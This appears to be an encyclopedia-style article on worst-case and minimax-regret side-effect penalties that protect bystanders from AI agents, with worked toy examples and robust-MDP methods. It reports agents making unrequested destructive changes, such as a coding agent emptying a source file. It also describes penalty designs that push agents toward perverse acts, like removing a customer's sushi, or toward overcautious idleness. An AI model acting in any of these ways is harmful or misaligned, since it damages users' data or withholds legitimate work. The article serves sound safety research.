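# Worst-case and minimax-regret penalties for side effects on bystanders

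## Side-effect penalties and uncertainty about the people affected

In artificial intelligence, a side effect is a change that an agent (a program or robot that chooses its own actions) causes while doing its task but that the task did not require. Many side effects affect bystanders, who are people or other agents that share the environment but did not set the agent's task. Designers can subtract a side-effect penalty from the agent's task reward for harm that its objective does not mention. To estimate that harm, the agent needs some idea of who is nearby and what they want, and usually it has only guesses. Worst-case and minimax-regret penalties both use a set of plausible bystanders. The agent judges each course of action by its score under the least favourable member of the set if the penalty is worst-case, or by how far it could fall short of the best available choice if the penalty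 is minimax-regret. The more common approach is to assign a probability to each guess and take an average.

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a self-driving car that speeds through a puddle and soaks the pedestrians beside it, and a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that locked onto the hair of a woman asleep on the floor. The car's driving is optimal if its model includes only travel time. An agent can avoid some side effects with little effect on its task, but others are unavoidable. If every road to the destination has puddles, for example, the car has to weigh making the trip against splashing pedestrians.

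A reward that covers only the task leaves out bystanders. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. A reward that covers only the box "may implicitly express indifference" over everything else, so the robot has reason to knock the vase over to save even a little time. A designer who thinks of the vase can add a penalty for breaking it, but nobody can list every such object in advance. The paper also points out that what matters is harm to others, and that change is only a stand-in for it: "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." On this view, whether a side effect should be penalized depends on the people it affects.

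Current language-model agents cause side effects too. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 150 benign tasks, each with one hidden test for success and another for a particular kind of damage. In one task, the user wants a script that appends one file's contents to another and can run repeatedly without adding them twice. The agent's script empties the source file, which the user had not asked it to change. On average, the agents completed 95% of the tasks, but only 37% without causing the damage. Chen and colleagues searched for wordings that had already led weaker agents to cause harm, so these results don't show how often agents cause damage in ordinary use.

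*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a lower figure for office work, from 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks that each contain some trap. Across 11 models, 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal also made a change the user had not authorised. Much of this comes from ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked first, and the share falls to 4.1% on unambiguous tasks. Some of these changes may have hurt nobody. Reports of AI agents damaging files better show how serious the harm can be, though not how often it happens. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 42% of such reports involve harm outside the project the agent was working on, and 40% of those with known recoverability describe losses that the user could not fully undo.

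### Adding a penalty to the task reward

Most research on penalties models the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP lists the states the world can be in, the actions available to the agent, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each step. A policy specifies which action to take in each state. A value function gives the total future reward to expect from a state under some policy, usually with later rewards counting slightly less. A bystander also has a value function, which measures how well that person can expect to do from the state in which the agent leaves the world. A drop in that value is a natural measure of harm.

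Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the penalised reward in a form that most later work shares:

reward = task reward − penalty weight × deviation from the baseline

The baseline is the situation with which the agent's effects are compared, and it is hard to choose. The starting state, though an obvious choice, can give the agent a reason to interfere with people. Krakovna and colleagues show this in a toy sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the starting state cannot be restored, so an agent penalized for every departure from that state has a reason to take the dish off the belt before the customer can eat it.

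The baseline could instead be what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer now gets the sushi, since that would have happened anyway. But this baseline causes a problem when the agent's task is to lift a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. The agent collects its reward for the rescue and then puts the vase back on the belt to stop the penalty.

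A stepwise baseline removes this incentive by comparing the result of the agent's latest action with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only that action. The agent is penalized once for each change, when it makes the change, and gains nothing by undoing the rescue. The agent has to simulate the future to catch delayed damage, and the rule also removes the reason for some tidying up that people would want. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase indoors. The stepwise penalty counts the damage to the vase when the agent opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce that penalty. Lindner and colleagues also note that doing nothing can be harmful. For example, a car on a highway will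 probably crash if its driver stops driving.

The deviation measure scores how bad a departure from the baseline is. Krakovna and colleagues average the loss in how easily the agent can reach each possible state, and attainable utility preservation, a related method, measures changes in the agent's ability to pursue a range of other goals. Both are based on the agent's own options. Lindner and colleagues give a reason to want more than a count of changes. In their example, a chemical plant penalized for the mass of its waste has an incentive to prefer a small amount of toxic waste to a large amount of harmless oxygen. The relevant difference between the two is their value to somebody. Krakovna and colleagues' general formula can account for this value, because it adds up changes in value over any chosen "sources of value", and a bystander can be one of them.

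The penalty weight sets how much harm counts against task reward. Krakovna and colleagues explain its role with the example of making an omelette. With a moderate weight, an agent will take a few extra seconds to walk round a vase rather than break it, but will still break eggs because the reward for the omelette is large enough. A ban on all irreversible changes would forbid the omelette too. A weight that is too small protects nobody, and one that is too large makes the agent ineffective. Designers often start with a high weight and lower it until the agent behaves as they want, but Lindner and colleagues warn that a single reduction may take the agent straight from doing nothing to behaving unsafely.

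*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to other agents directly, by adding a share of their reward to the acting agent's own. This rewards help as well as discouraging harm, so it is slightly broader than a penalty. In one test environment, a small grid world, two agents each need to build a box in a factory that has only one key. An agent that maximizes only its own reward leaves with the key and scores −24, while the other agent, stuck outside, scores −123. Returning the key lowers the first agent's score by 1 point and raises the second's by 90, so any weight above 1/90 on the other's reward is enough to make the first agent return it. Above a weight of 1, the first agent waits and lets the other use the key first, which swaps their scores without changing the total. The weights are easy to interpret here because both agents have the same goal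 and their rewards are in the same units. Real bystanders have no such common scale, as Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge.

### What an agent can get wrong about a bystander

The considerate agent in that grid world also knew that another agent was present, that this other agent wanted a box, and what routine it would follow to get one. In most real settings, each of these is uncertain. A bystander model is a single hypothesis that specifies whether a bystander is present, what they want, and how well they pursue it.

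Research on vehicles and mobile robots deals most explicitly with uncertainty about whether anyone is present. A parked van may hide a pedestrian, and *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) treats driving near one as a problem of uncertainty about the pedestrian's "existence, state, and intentions". *Inferring Occluded Agent Behavior in Dynamic Games from Noise Corrupted Observations* (2023) considers two hypotheses, that hidden agents exist and that they do not. The robot minimises its expected cost over both until it expects to see behind the obstacle, and from then on it has a separate plan for each case. In both settings the main harm is a collision, which every pedestrian wants to avoid, whereas someone who shares an office or a file system with an agent could object to many different side effects.

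*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) focuses on uncertainty about the bystander's goals. A bystander here is an agent who can act in the environment but is not the target of assistance. For example, a scheduling assistant might keep reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager until the rest of the team can't find one. Because the assistant does not know the bystander's goals, Yang and colleagues measure how much the bystander's own actions still influence what happens next, which does not depend on those goals. They trained assistants to help one user in randomly generated 5×5 grid worlds. Compared with an assistant that acts at random, the trained assistants reduced the bystander's influence in 27% to 96% of the layouts, depending on their abilities and objective. The 96% came from assistants that inferred the user's goal and could also freeze the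 bystander in place. In another layout, the bystander starts out trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant never moves the box because the user never needs that corner. These are small simulations with simple bystanders, so the percentages are weak evidence about real offices. The harm arises because the assistant's objective gives no weight to the bystander, which is the mechanism Amodei and colleagues described.

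The assumption that people are rational is easier to overlook. People are forgetful and short-sighted, and an agent that assumes otherwise will misread what they do. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives a grid-world example. A person who looks only a few steps ahead walks to a nearby reward and never notices one further off. An observer who takes the person to be nearly rational concludes that the near reward can't be much worse than the far one. A mistake about how well somebody pursues their goals thus becomes a mistake about what the goals are. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that small, adversarially chosen errors in a model of human behaviour can produce arbitrarily large errors in the inferred goals. They also show that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the goals grows only in proportion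 to the error in the model. Both papers concern a system that learns the goals of a person it observes. An agent will often have seen much less of a bystander than of its own user, so the problem is probably no milder there.

An agent can assign a probability to each of its bystander models, or it can keep a plausible set, which is a list of the models it doesn't rule out. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues define a version of each approach. Their averaging agent weights every possible value function by its probability. Their worst-case agent uses the value function that gives the lowest value among all those with a probability above zero, so a one-in-a-million model counts as much as a near-certain one.

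The two versions behave differently in a simple test where an agent plays with a doll and must leave it somewhere for others. With averaging, the agent leaves the doll close to most of them, while under the worst-case rule it leaves the doll where the person furthest away has the shortest walk. The entries on the list here are different people, so the worst case protects whoever would be worst off. The entries can also be rival guesses about one person, or about whether anybody is there at all, and then the worst case protects against the agent's own ignorance. From here on, "plausible set" means a set of guesses. Specifying one requires less knowledge than specifying a probability distribution, which is an advantage because Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues leave open where a realistic distribution would come from, but somebody still has to decide which guesses to include.

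### The workshop with one key

A small invented example, similar to the grid world with the factory, shows the differences exactly. A robot has a job to do in a workshop that has one key. It can do the job and keep the key for next time (action A, task reward 10), do the job and return the key to its hook, which takes some time (action B, task reward 8), or do nothing (action C, task reward 0). Each action stands for a whole policy.

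The robot considers three bystander models. Under M1 nobody comes. Under M2 someone needs the key and loses 20 if the robot keeps it, or 2 if they only have to wait for it. Under M3 any entry into the workshop disturbs someone, who loses 9 whether or not the robot returns the key to its hook. The baseline is the result of doing nothing and the penalty weight is 1, so each score is the task reward minus the harm.

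| Action | M1: nobody comes | M2: someone needs the key | M3: any entry disturbs someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: keep the key | 10 | −10 | 1 |
| B: return the key | 8 | 6 | −1 |
| C: do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the robot averages with a probability of 0.9 for M1 and 0.05 for each of the others, keeping the key scores 0.9 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 + 0.05 × 1 = 8.55. Returning it scores 7.45 and doing nothing scores 0, so the robot keeps the key.

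Under maximin, the worst-case rule, the robot compares the lowest score in each row and chooses the policy with the highest one. The lowest scores are −10 for keeping the key, −1 for returning it and 0 for doing nothing, so the robot does nothing and stays out of the workshop.

Minimax regret needs one more step. Regret, under a given model, is the gap between the best achievable score and the score of the policy chosen. The best achievable scores are 10 if nobody comes, 6 if someone needs the key and 1 if any entry disturbs someone. Subtracting each row from these gives the regrets:

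| Action | Regret under M1 | Regret under M2 | Regret under M3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: keep the key | 0 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| B: return the key | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| C: do nothing | 10 | 6 | 1 | 10 |

The policy with the smallest largest regret is to return the key. So the three rules recommend three different actions on the same numbers.

The averaging robot's choice depends on *p*, the probability that someone needs the key. Keeping the key scores 2 points more than returning it under M1 and M3, but 16 points less under M2. Keeping it is therefore better on average only while 2 × (1 − *p*) > 16 × *p*, or *p* < 1/9. Above that, the averaging robot returns the key too. If it estimates *p* at 5% when the true value is 15%, it keeps the key when by its own standard it should return it, and an error of that size is not unusual in estimates about strangers.

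The two rules that ignore probabilities are also sensitive to small changes in the setup. If M3 is removed from the list, the lowest scores become −10, 6 and 0, so the maximin robot goes in and returns the key. It does the same if M3 stays and the penalty weight drops from 1 to 0.8, because returning the key then scores 0.8 at worst. Doing nothing wins narrowly in the original table, partly because inaction is the baseline, so an idle robot can never be penalized for harm.

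One point of disagreement between supporters and critics of these penalties is whether caution really bounds the damage. Amodei and colleagues hoped for methods that would "prevent or at least bound" incidental harm. On paper, the workshop robot has such a bound, because returning the key keeps it within 2 points of the best possible score whichever of the three models is true. But the bound covers only those three models. The table leaves out anyone who was counting on the robot to unlock the workshop for them, and that person could lose a good deal from an idle robot with a perfect worst-case score.

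The maximin robot's caution can make it less useful. It gives up a job worth 8 or 10 points to protect a bystander to whom the averaging robot gave a 5% chance of existing, and a robot that reasons this way about every job may do nothing useful at all. Milder consideration for bystanders can also leave the user worse off. Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to value the plain sum of the user's and the bystander's influence, with no worst-case term. The bystander did better in 52% of the 106 layouts where the ordinary assistant had done harm, with no significant effect in the rest, and the user's reward fell significantly.

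## The case for judging harm by the worst plausible bystander

A robot in an unfamiliar building can rarely say how likely it is to meet somebody there, or how likely that person is to mind what it does. It can more easily say which possibilities it can't exclude. The worst-case rule, maximin, needs only that list of possibilities. In symbols:

chosen policy = the π with the highest value of [ min over M in the plausible set of J(π, M) ]

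Here J(π, M) is the score of policy π, meaning task reward minus weighted harm, if bystander model M is true.

Doing without probabilities matters most for rare harms. Suppose a shortcut earns a cleaning robot 1 extra point, and the robot puts the chance that it ruins somebody's work, a harm of 5,000, at one in 10,000. The average harm is 0.5, so an averaging robot takes the shortcut. If the estimate is right, that is reasonable over many jobs. But when the bystanders are strangers, nobody has the experience to check such an estimate, and if the true chance is one in 1,000, the average harm is 5 and the shortcut is a mistake. The maximin robot goes the long way round whatever the chance is, and loses 1 point. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues give much the same reason for including a worst-case reward among their proposals, saying it may help in "avoiding rare disastrous outcomes".

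Maximin also guarantees a minimum score. Let v be the chosen policy's lowest score across the bystander models in the set. If the true model is in the set, the policy scores at least v under it. The guarantee doesn't use probabilities for the models, so errors in those probabilities can't invalidate it. If the environment itself involves chance, J is an expected score, and a single run can still score below v.

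The worst-case rule limits how much harm the chosen policy can do. Let R be the policy's task reward, H the harm it does under the true model, λ the penalty weight and v the policy's worst-case score. Then R − λH ≥ v, so H ≤ (R − v)/λ. If doing nothing is an option and counts as harmless under every model, v can't be below 0, so the harm is at most R/λ. With a weight of 1, a robot doing a job worth 10 points can do at most 10 points of harm to any bystander its models describe. Averaging over the models limits only the average harm to R/λ, so a bystander whose model has probability p could suffer as much as R/(λp). For p = 1/10,000, that is 10,000 times the maximin limit. This is probably the strongest formal argument for the worst-case rule, but it holds only if the true model is in the set.

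### Three ways to count what others can expect

The proposal by Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues is the closest that the literature comes to a worst-case rule for bystanders. They simplify the situation to two stages. The acting agent does its task alone and finishes, and then other agents use the same environment, each following a fixed policy, like students who take turns in a shared kitchen. The acting agent has a finite list of possible value functions V for whoever comes next, each with a probability P(V). At the last step, it receives credit for the state s′ in which it leaves the world:

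- before the last step: α₁ × own reward
- at the last step: α₁ × own reward + γ × α₂ × F(s′)

The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set how much the agent's own reward and other people's prospects count, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. F takes one of three forms, where s₀ is the starting state:

| Form | F(s′) |
|---|---|
| Expected value | Σ P(V) × V(s′) |
| Worst case | min V(s′) over all V with P(V) > 0 |
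| Negative change | Σ P(V) × min(V(s′), V(s₀)) |

The expected-value and worst-case forms reward the agent for helping people as well as for not harming them. The negative-change form caps each value at its starting level, so the agent loses credit for damage but gets none for improvements. That makes it an ordinary penalty, but it still averages over the models, so none of the three forms is both a penalty for harm and a worst-case rule.

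The gap matters, because the lowest value on the list may belong to a model under which the agent's choice makes no difference. Suppose that under one model the next person will have a terrible day whatever the robot does, with a value of −100. Under another, they need a key and get −10 if the robot returns it or −60 if it doesn't. The minimum is −100 either way, so the worst-case form gives the robot no reason to return the key. Combining the two ideas would fix this:

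F(s′) = min over V of min(V(s′) − V(s₀), 0)

If the key starts on its hook, the combined form scores keeping it at −50 and returning it at 0. This form has the drawbacks of any starting-state baseline, but it measures the greatest harm done to any plausible bystander rather than how badly off the worst-off bystander is.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues illustrate their three forms with the doll mentioned earlier. The acting agent and five others enter a grid from different points, and each wants to play with the doll and leave. Each step loses an agent 1 point, and the weight on others' prospects is 10. The averaging form favors most of the agents, and the worst-case form favors whoever is furthest away. Under the negative-change form, the acting agent leaves the doll where it found it, because moving it would lengthen one agent's walk and the cap removes any credit for shortening the others'.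 An agent that considers only its own reward takes the doll with it when it leaves.

The doll's worst case is a matter of fairness between people. Where their goals are uncertain too, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues offer a separate formula. If Vᵢⱼ is the j-th guess about person i, the final term becomes:

γ × min over i of [ αᵢ × Σⱼ P(Vᵢⱼ) × Vᵢⱼ(s′) ]

This averages over the guesses about each person and then takes the worst-off person, so the result can differ from the worst guess. In an invented example, a robot can leave a trolley in a corridor or in a storeroom. Ben gets −4 if the trolley is in the corridor and −12 if he has to fetch it from the storeroom. Ana gets −5 if it is in the storeroom. If it is in the corridor, she gets −2, unless she uses a wheelchair, in which case the trolley traps her and she gets −50. The robot estimates a 10% chance that she uses a wheelchair.

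| Trolley left in | Ana, on average | Ben | Worst-off person | Worst guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | −6.8 | −4 | −6.8 | −50 |
| Storeroom | −5 | −12 | −12 | −12 |

With all the weights αᵢ equal, a robot that looks after the worst-off person leaves the trolley in the corridor, and one that guards against its worst guess puts it in the storeroom. Only the second robot protects Ana from its own ignorance about her. A later paper on serving people with different values, *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024), adds a softer version of the fairness rule, which gives larger weights to people with lower expected returns instead of all the weight to the lowest. It reports no new experiments.

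All these versions apply the penalty only when the agent finishes, so an agent that expects a large penalty has a reason never to finish. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that the agent will still finish if it doesn't discount the future, every step gives it a negative reward, and some policy is certain to finish from any state. Under these conditions, an agent that never finished would accumulate unlimited losses. They state the result for the expected-value form, but the argument also works for the minimum, because the final term is finite in both.

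### What the grid-world experiments tested

The grid world with one factory key gives the clearest numbers. In this version, both agents act at the same time. The second follows a fixed routine, waiting by the key's storage place if it needs the key and can't find it.

| Weight on the second agent's reward | Acting agent | Second agent | Total | What the acting agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | −24 | −123 | −147 | leaves with the key |
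| Between 1/90 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 | returns the key on its way out |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 | lets the other agent go first |

These numbers come from a test of the averaged reward. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues only illustrated the worst-case rule, with the doll example. In the test, the acting agent knew exactly what the second agent wanted, so its list contained a single model, and the average and the minimum were the same number. The table shows how the weight changes behaviour, but it would look the same under either rule, so it isn't evidence against the worst-case rule.

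The same is true of their kitchen experiments, which compare an agent that considers the next person's abilities with one that imagines itself in the next person's place. In one scenario, cooking with peanuts contaminates the kitchen. An ordinary clean takes one step and a full disinfection takes two. The agent that imagines itself coming back does the ordinary clean, so the next cook, who has an allergy, can't cook at all. The agent that models the allergy disinfects, and the next cook loses nothing. In another scenario, a tall agent that plans for its own return may put the salt on the top shelf, so a shorter person needs an extra step.

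The peanut scenario would be a good test of maximin with one change, making the agent unsure whether the next cook has an allergy. Suppose a cook who can't cook loses 100 points. Disinfecting takes one more step than cleaning, so with equal weights an averaging agent disinfects if it puts the chance of an allergy above 1%. A maximin agent disinfects as long as an allergy is possible. Few people would call one extra step excessive when it avoids a large loss whose probability the agent has no good way to estimate.

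More concern for others isn't always better, though. In a version of the factory where the agents take turns, the first agent can give up 12 points to carry extra wood to the factory for the second. At high weights it does so, and the two agents' combined reward falls. The high weight causes this drop, which would also occur under maximin.

### Keeping other people's goals within reach

It is easier to list the things a bystander might want to do than to specify the bystander's value function. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) uses such a list. It works with symbolic planning, in which a state is a set of true statements and a plan is a sequence of actions that makes the goal statements true. A plan has a "goal side effect" on another agent if that agent could have reached some goal before the plan and can't afterwards. A plan's score is the total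 weight of the goals it puts out of reach, and the best plan has the lowest score.

A planner can find the acting agent's least harmful plan once the problem is converted into an ordinary planning problem with costs. After the acting agent has reached its own goal, the planner takes each listed agent in turn, searches for a way that agent could reach its goal from the resulting state, and then resets the state for the next agent. It can give up on a goal by adding that goal's weight to the total cost. The lowest-cost complete solution therefore starts with the acting agent's least harmful plan.

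Their main example has a robot truck driving to a factory through a grid. Every cell it touches becomes oily, and no animal can enter an oily cell. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain. The truck can clean up to three cells. If it ignores the animals, it blocks all three goals. The best plan blocks only one. A plan that minimises all unrequested changes reduces them from 17 to 13 but still blocks all three goals. Klassen and McIlraith, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)*, had called minimising all change a "conservative stance" for an agent without better information. In another test problem, it was worse than taking no precaution, because it reduced unrequested changes from six to two but blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open.

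Plans that protected goals blocked none of them in 11 of 12 test problems, though ordinary plans also blocked none in seven of those 11. Planning to protect goals took between 14 and 97 seconds per problem, not counting the conversion, while ordinary planning took at most half a second. When the truck protects only goals, its best plan lets the raccoon reach the fountain, but not by its original path. Klassen and colleagues can also protect a particular route to a goal, which spares the other agent from having to replan.

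The weights can be probabilities, in which case the best plan has the highest chance of leaving the next agent's goal open. They can also be equal, so that the agent counts lost goals without estimating how likely each one is. Maximin's main attraction is that it doesn't need those estimates either, but the truck example shows how counting can work better. The truck would have to clean four cells to save all three goals, and it can clean only three, so every plan blocks at least one goal. Counting favours plans that block fewer goals, but strict maximin treats blocking one goal the same as blocking three, and the truck won't clean if cleaning lowers its reward at all.

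The same thing would happen in a mail-room example from Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues. The acting agent has to leave a key for whichever of five agents comes next. Two of them can enter the nearest room, four can enter a second room, and all five can enter a common area further away. As the weight on others rises from 1 to 5 to 25, an averaging agent moves the key from the nearest room to the second room and then to the common area. A maximin agent would never choose the second room, because it is a longer walk and one agent still can't enter. It would leave the key in the nearest room until the weight was high enough, and then in the common area. Breaking ties between worst cases by comparing the next-worst cases wouldn't change this, because the longer walk makes the second room's worst score strictly lower than the nearest room's. That tie-breaking rule would help in the truck example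 only if cleaning didn't lower the agent's score.

### Computing the worst case step by step

An agent with a handful of policies can check each one against each model, as in the workshop with one key. Most agents have far too many policies for that. The standard method for handling so many comes from operations research, where the uncertainty is about how the world responds to actions and the problems don't usually involve bystanders. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, observe that the best policy for an MDP can be very sensitive to its transition probabilities, which people often estimate badly. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, makes the same point. Both form a robust MDP by replacing each estimated probability distribution with a set of distributions, then plan for the worst one in the set.

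In an ordinary MDP, the Bellman equation defines the value of a state as the best achievable sum of the next reward and the value of the state that follows. The robust version adds a minimum inside the maximum:

V(s) = max over a of { min over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′) × [ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ] }

P(s, a) is the set of transition distributions that the agent considers possible after action a in state s. To solve the equation, the agent starts with any guess at V and updates it repeatedly. In each round, it finds the distribution in the set that gives the lowest total for each state and action, then assigns each state the value of its best action. Each round multiplies the distance between the guess and the true solution by at most γ, so the guesses converge. The resulting V is a lower bound on what the agent can expect, which is again the maximin guarantee.

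Iyengar builds the sets from data. For a 95% set, the agent keeps every distribution close enough to the observed frequencies that the set should contain the true one 95% of the time, so more observations give a smaller set. In his simulated stopping problems, the robust policy at that level gave up about 15% of its value if the estimates were right, but its worst-case value was more than 2.5 times that of the ordinary policy. He suggests that the loss was small because the two policies differed in only a few critical states. The robust policy took a little under twice as long to compute as the ordinary one with 500 states, and nearly five times as long with 2,000. These were preliminary trials on random problems that involved no people. They show that worst-case planning can sacrifice little value when the agent has data, but an agent will seldom have much data on a particular stranger.

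The robust Bellman equation is valid only under an assumption called rectangularity. *Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) describes this as allowing a different distribution from the set to apply each time the agent meets a given state and action, so the worst case at one step does not limit the worst case at the next. Iyengar explains this by imagining an adversary who sees the agent's policy and then picks the probabilities freely at every step.

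He also gives an example where the assumption fails. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion. Somebody draws a ball, announces whether it is green, and reveals its exact colour later. Both announcements depend on one unknown number, the share of blue balls. Rectangularity lets the adversary use one share for the first announcement and another for the second, as though somebody had swapped the urn in between.

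### One person, two doors

A bystander usually has a fixed goal. Suppose a person wants to leave by one of two doors, and a robot moving furniture has to block the left door for a while and then the right. Blocking the door the person wants does 5 points of harm, and blocking the other does none.

| | Person wants the left door | Person wants the right door | Worst goal chosen again at each step |
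|---|---|---|---|
| Robot blocks the left door | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Robot blocks the right door | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Total harm | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Suppose a robot moving furniture blocks the left door and then the right one. If a bystander's goal is fixed, the worst harm is 5. A calculation that picks the worst goal separately at each step gives 10, because it allows for a person who wants the left door while it is blocked and then wants the right one. If moving the furniture is worth 7 points and the penalty weight is 1, the job scores at least 2 for any goal a person could actually have, but the robot calculates −3 and refuses. With n doors, the worst harm is still 5 but the calculated harm is 5n, so the error grows with the length of the job.

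The guarantee still holds, though it is much weaker. The imaginary people who change their minds only add to the set, so the true score can't fall below the calculated one. Iyengar thinks rectangularity is often reasonable when the uncertainty at different steps has separate sources. The weaker guarantee therefore matters less for a robot crossing a busy station, which meets a different person at nearly every step, than for one that shares an office with one colleague.

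Iyengar proves that if the agent's policy depends only on the current state, it makes no difference whether the adversary can change the probabilities between two visits to the same state. This result does not remove the problem, because the two doors involve different states that are linked by the person's goal.

A better method is available when the models differ only in what the person wants and agree about how the world responds to the robot. The robot can then choose how often to take each action in each state. Total harm under each goal is a weighted sum of those frequencies, so linear programming, a standard and efficient method, can find the policy with the highest worst score while holding each goal fixed. The policy may have to include some random choices. In the example, this method gives the correct answer of 2, and the robot moves the furniture.

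The problem is harder when the models also disagree about how a person will move or react. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) states that with arbitrary links between states, even calculating the worst case of a given policy is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. The calculation is efficient for a restricted kind of link that the paper describes, and the resulting policy does better than one that treats each state separately, both in the worst case and under the estimated probabilities. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that the step-by-step equation still holds for sets of a related kind, in which a few shared factors drive the probabilities in many states. Neither result helps with the doors, because a step-by-step calculation is exact only if the worst cases at different steps can occur together,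 and the same person cannot want only the left door and only the right door.

The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) survey several other sets that drop the assumption. One, called "Lightning-Does-not-Strike-Twice", caps how many times the world may depart from its expected behaviour. If the robot expects nobody to mind and allows for one exception, the worst harm at the doors is 5 again. But somebody has to choose the cap, and a cap of one is too low if two people are waiting.

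The worst-case form that Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues propose mostly avoids the problem, because the agent takes the minimum once, at the end, and no goal can change along the way. The problem returns when outcomes are random. Suppose the robot lets go of a trolley that is equally likely to roll in front of either door. Whichever door the person wants, the expected harm is 2.5. But the agent takes the minimum after the trolley has stopped, when the worst goal is always the blocked door, so the expected penalty is 5. This did not show up in their tests because all the environments were deterministic.

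### Caution about the designer's own wishes

Some earlier work on cautious planning in AI safety concerned the designer's wishes, not those of bystanders. A reward that works in the training situations its designer had in mind may be no guide when the agent meets something new, such as a type of terrain that was absent from training. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, not as a definition of it. The agent works out which true objectives could have led the designer to write that reward for those training situations. If some feature of the world had no bearing on training, many objectives remain possible, and the agent plans risk-aversely across them. The paper's experiments suggested that this can reduce side effects from badly specified rewards.

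This reasoning extends fairly naturally to bystanders. If nobody else was in the building during training, a reward that omits other people is no evidence that the designer is indifferent to them. An agent that reasons this way has a principled basis for its plausible set, but that set covers what the designer might want for bystanders rather than what they want for themselves.

Later work has mostly kept the probabilities and added caution. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, a 2023 project, updates the distribution over possible rewards in batches as the agent meets new situations, and computes a risk-averse policy from it each time. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) applies caution during training by making the agent learn less from rewards that are likely to be wrong.

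In an example from *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent in a grid world knows the reward of every tile except one, which lies on the shortest path to its goal. Its initial belief about that tile's reward is a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 10. When the agent plans with its average estimates after learning, crossing the tile is worth 8.0 and going round is worth 5.2, so it crosses. When it subtracts two standard deviations from each estimate, crossing is worth 2.7 and it goes round. The drop from 8.0 to 2.7 implies a standard deviation of about 2.65, so if the value of going round is nearly certain, subtracting just over one standard deviation would be enough to change the decision.

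The unknown tile in this example has no strict worst case, because a normal distribution gives some probability to any loss, however large. The same is true of a stranger who might conceivably mind anything to any degree. Before an agent can use maximin, somebody has to decide which possibilities are plausible enough to include, and that decision brings back much of the judgement about likelihood that the rule was supposed to avoid.

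## The case for minimising the largest regret

Maximin keeps the workshop robot idle regardless of the 8 or 10 points of work it gives up if nobody is there. Minimax regret counts those points. A policy has regret under a bystander model only if another policy would have scored higher under the same model. If nobody comes, the robot could have scored 10, so doing nothing has a regret of 10.

Regret also filters out models in which the agent's choice makes no difference. In one such model, the next person has a terrible day whatever the robot does, which left the robot with no reason to return the key under the worst-case penalty. Both actions have a regret of 0 in that model. In the other model, the person needs the key and keeping it has a regret of 50, so the robot returns it under the regret rule. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Engelen, Junges and colleagues,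 2026) makes the general point that a low worst-case score may reflect a bad policy or an environment that is hard for every policy. Like nearly all research on minimax regret, the paper is about planning with uncertain rewards or dynamics and involves no bystanders.

### A limit on the cost of not knowing

The rule goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, who suggested it in the early 1950s but did not endorse it, as Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, point out. Their paper, which they first presented in 2009, applies the rule to an MDP whose rewards are uncertain because users find it hard to put numbers on what they want. They describe a policy by a list *f* of how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. If *r* lists the rewards, the policy's total expected reward is the product r·f.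 The definition then has three stages:

- regret of f under r: R(f, r) = max over g of (r·g − r·f)
- maximum regret of f: MR(f) = max over r in the plausible set of R(f, r)
- minimax regret: MMR = min over f of MR(f)

Here g is the rival policy that is best for the rewards r. The definition applies to bystanders if each r is the task reward minus the weighted harm under one bystander model.

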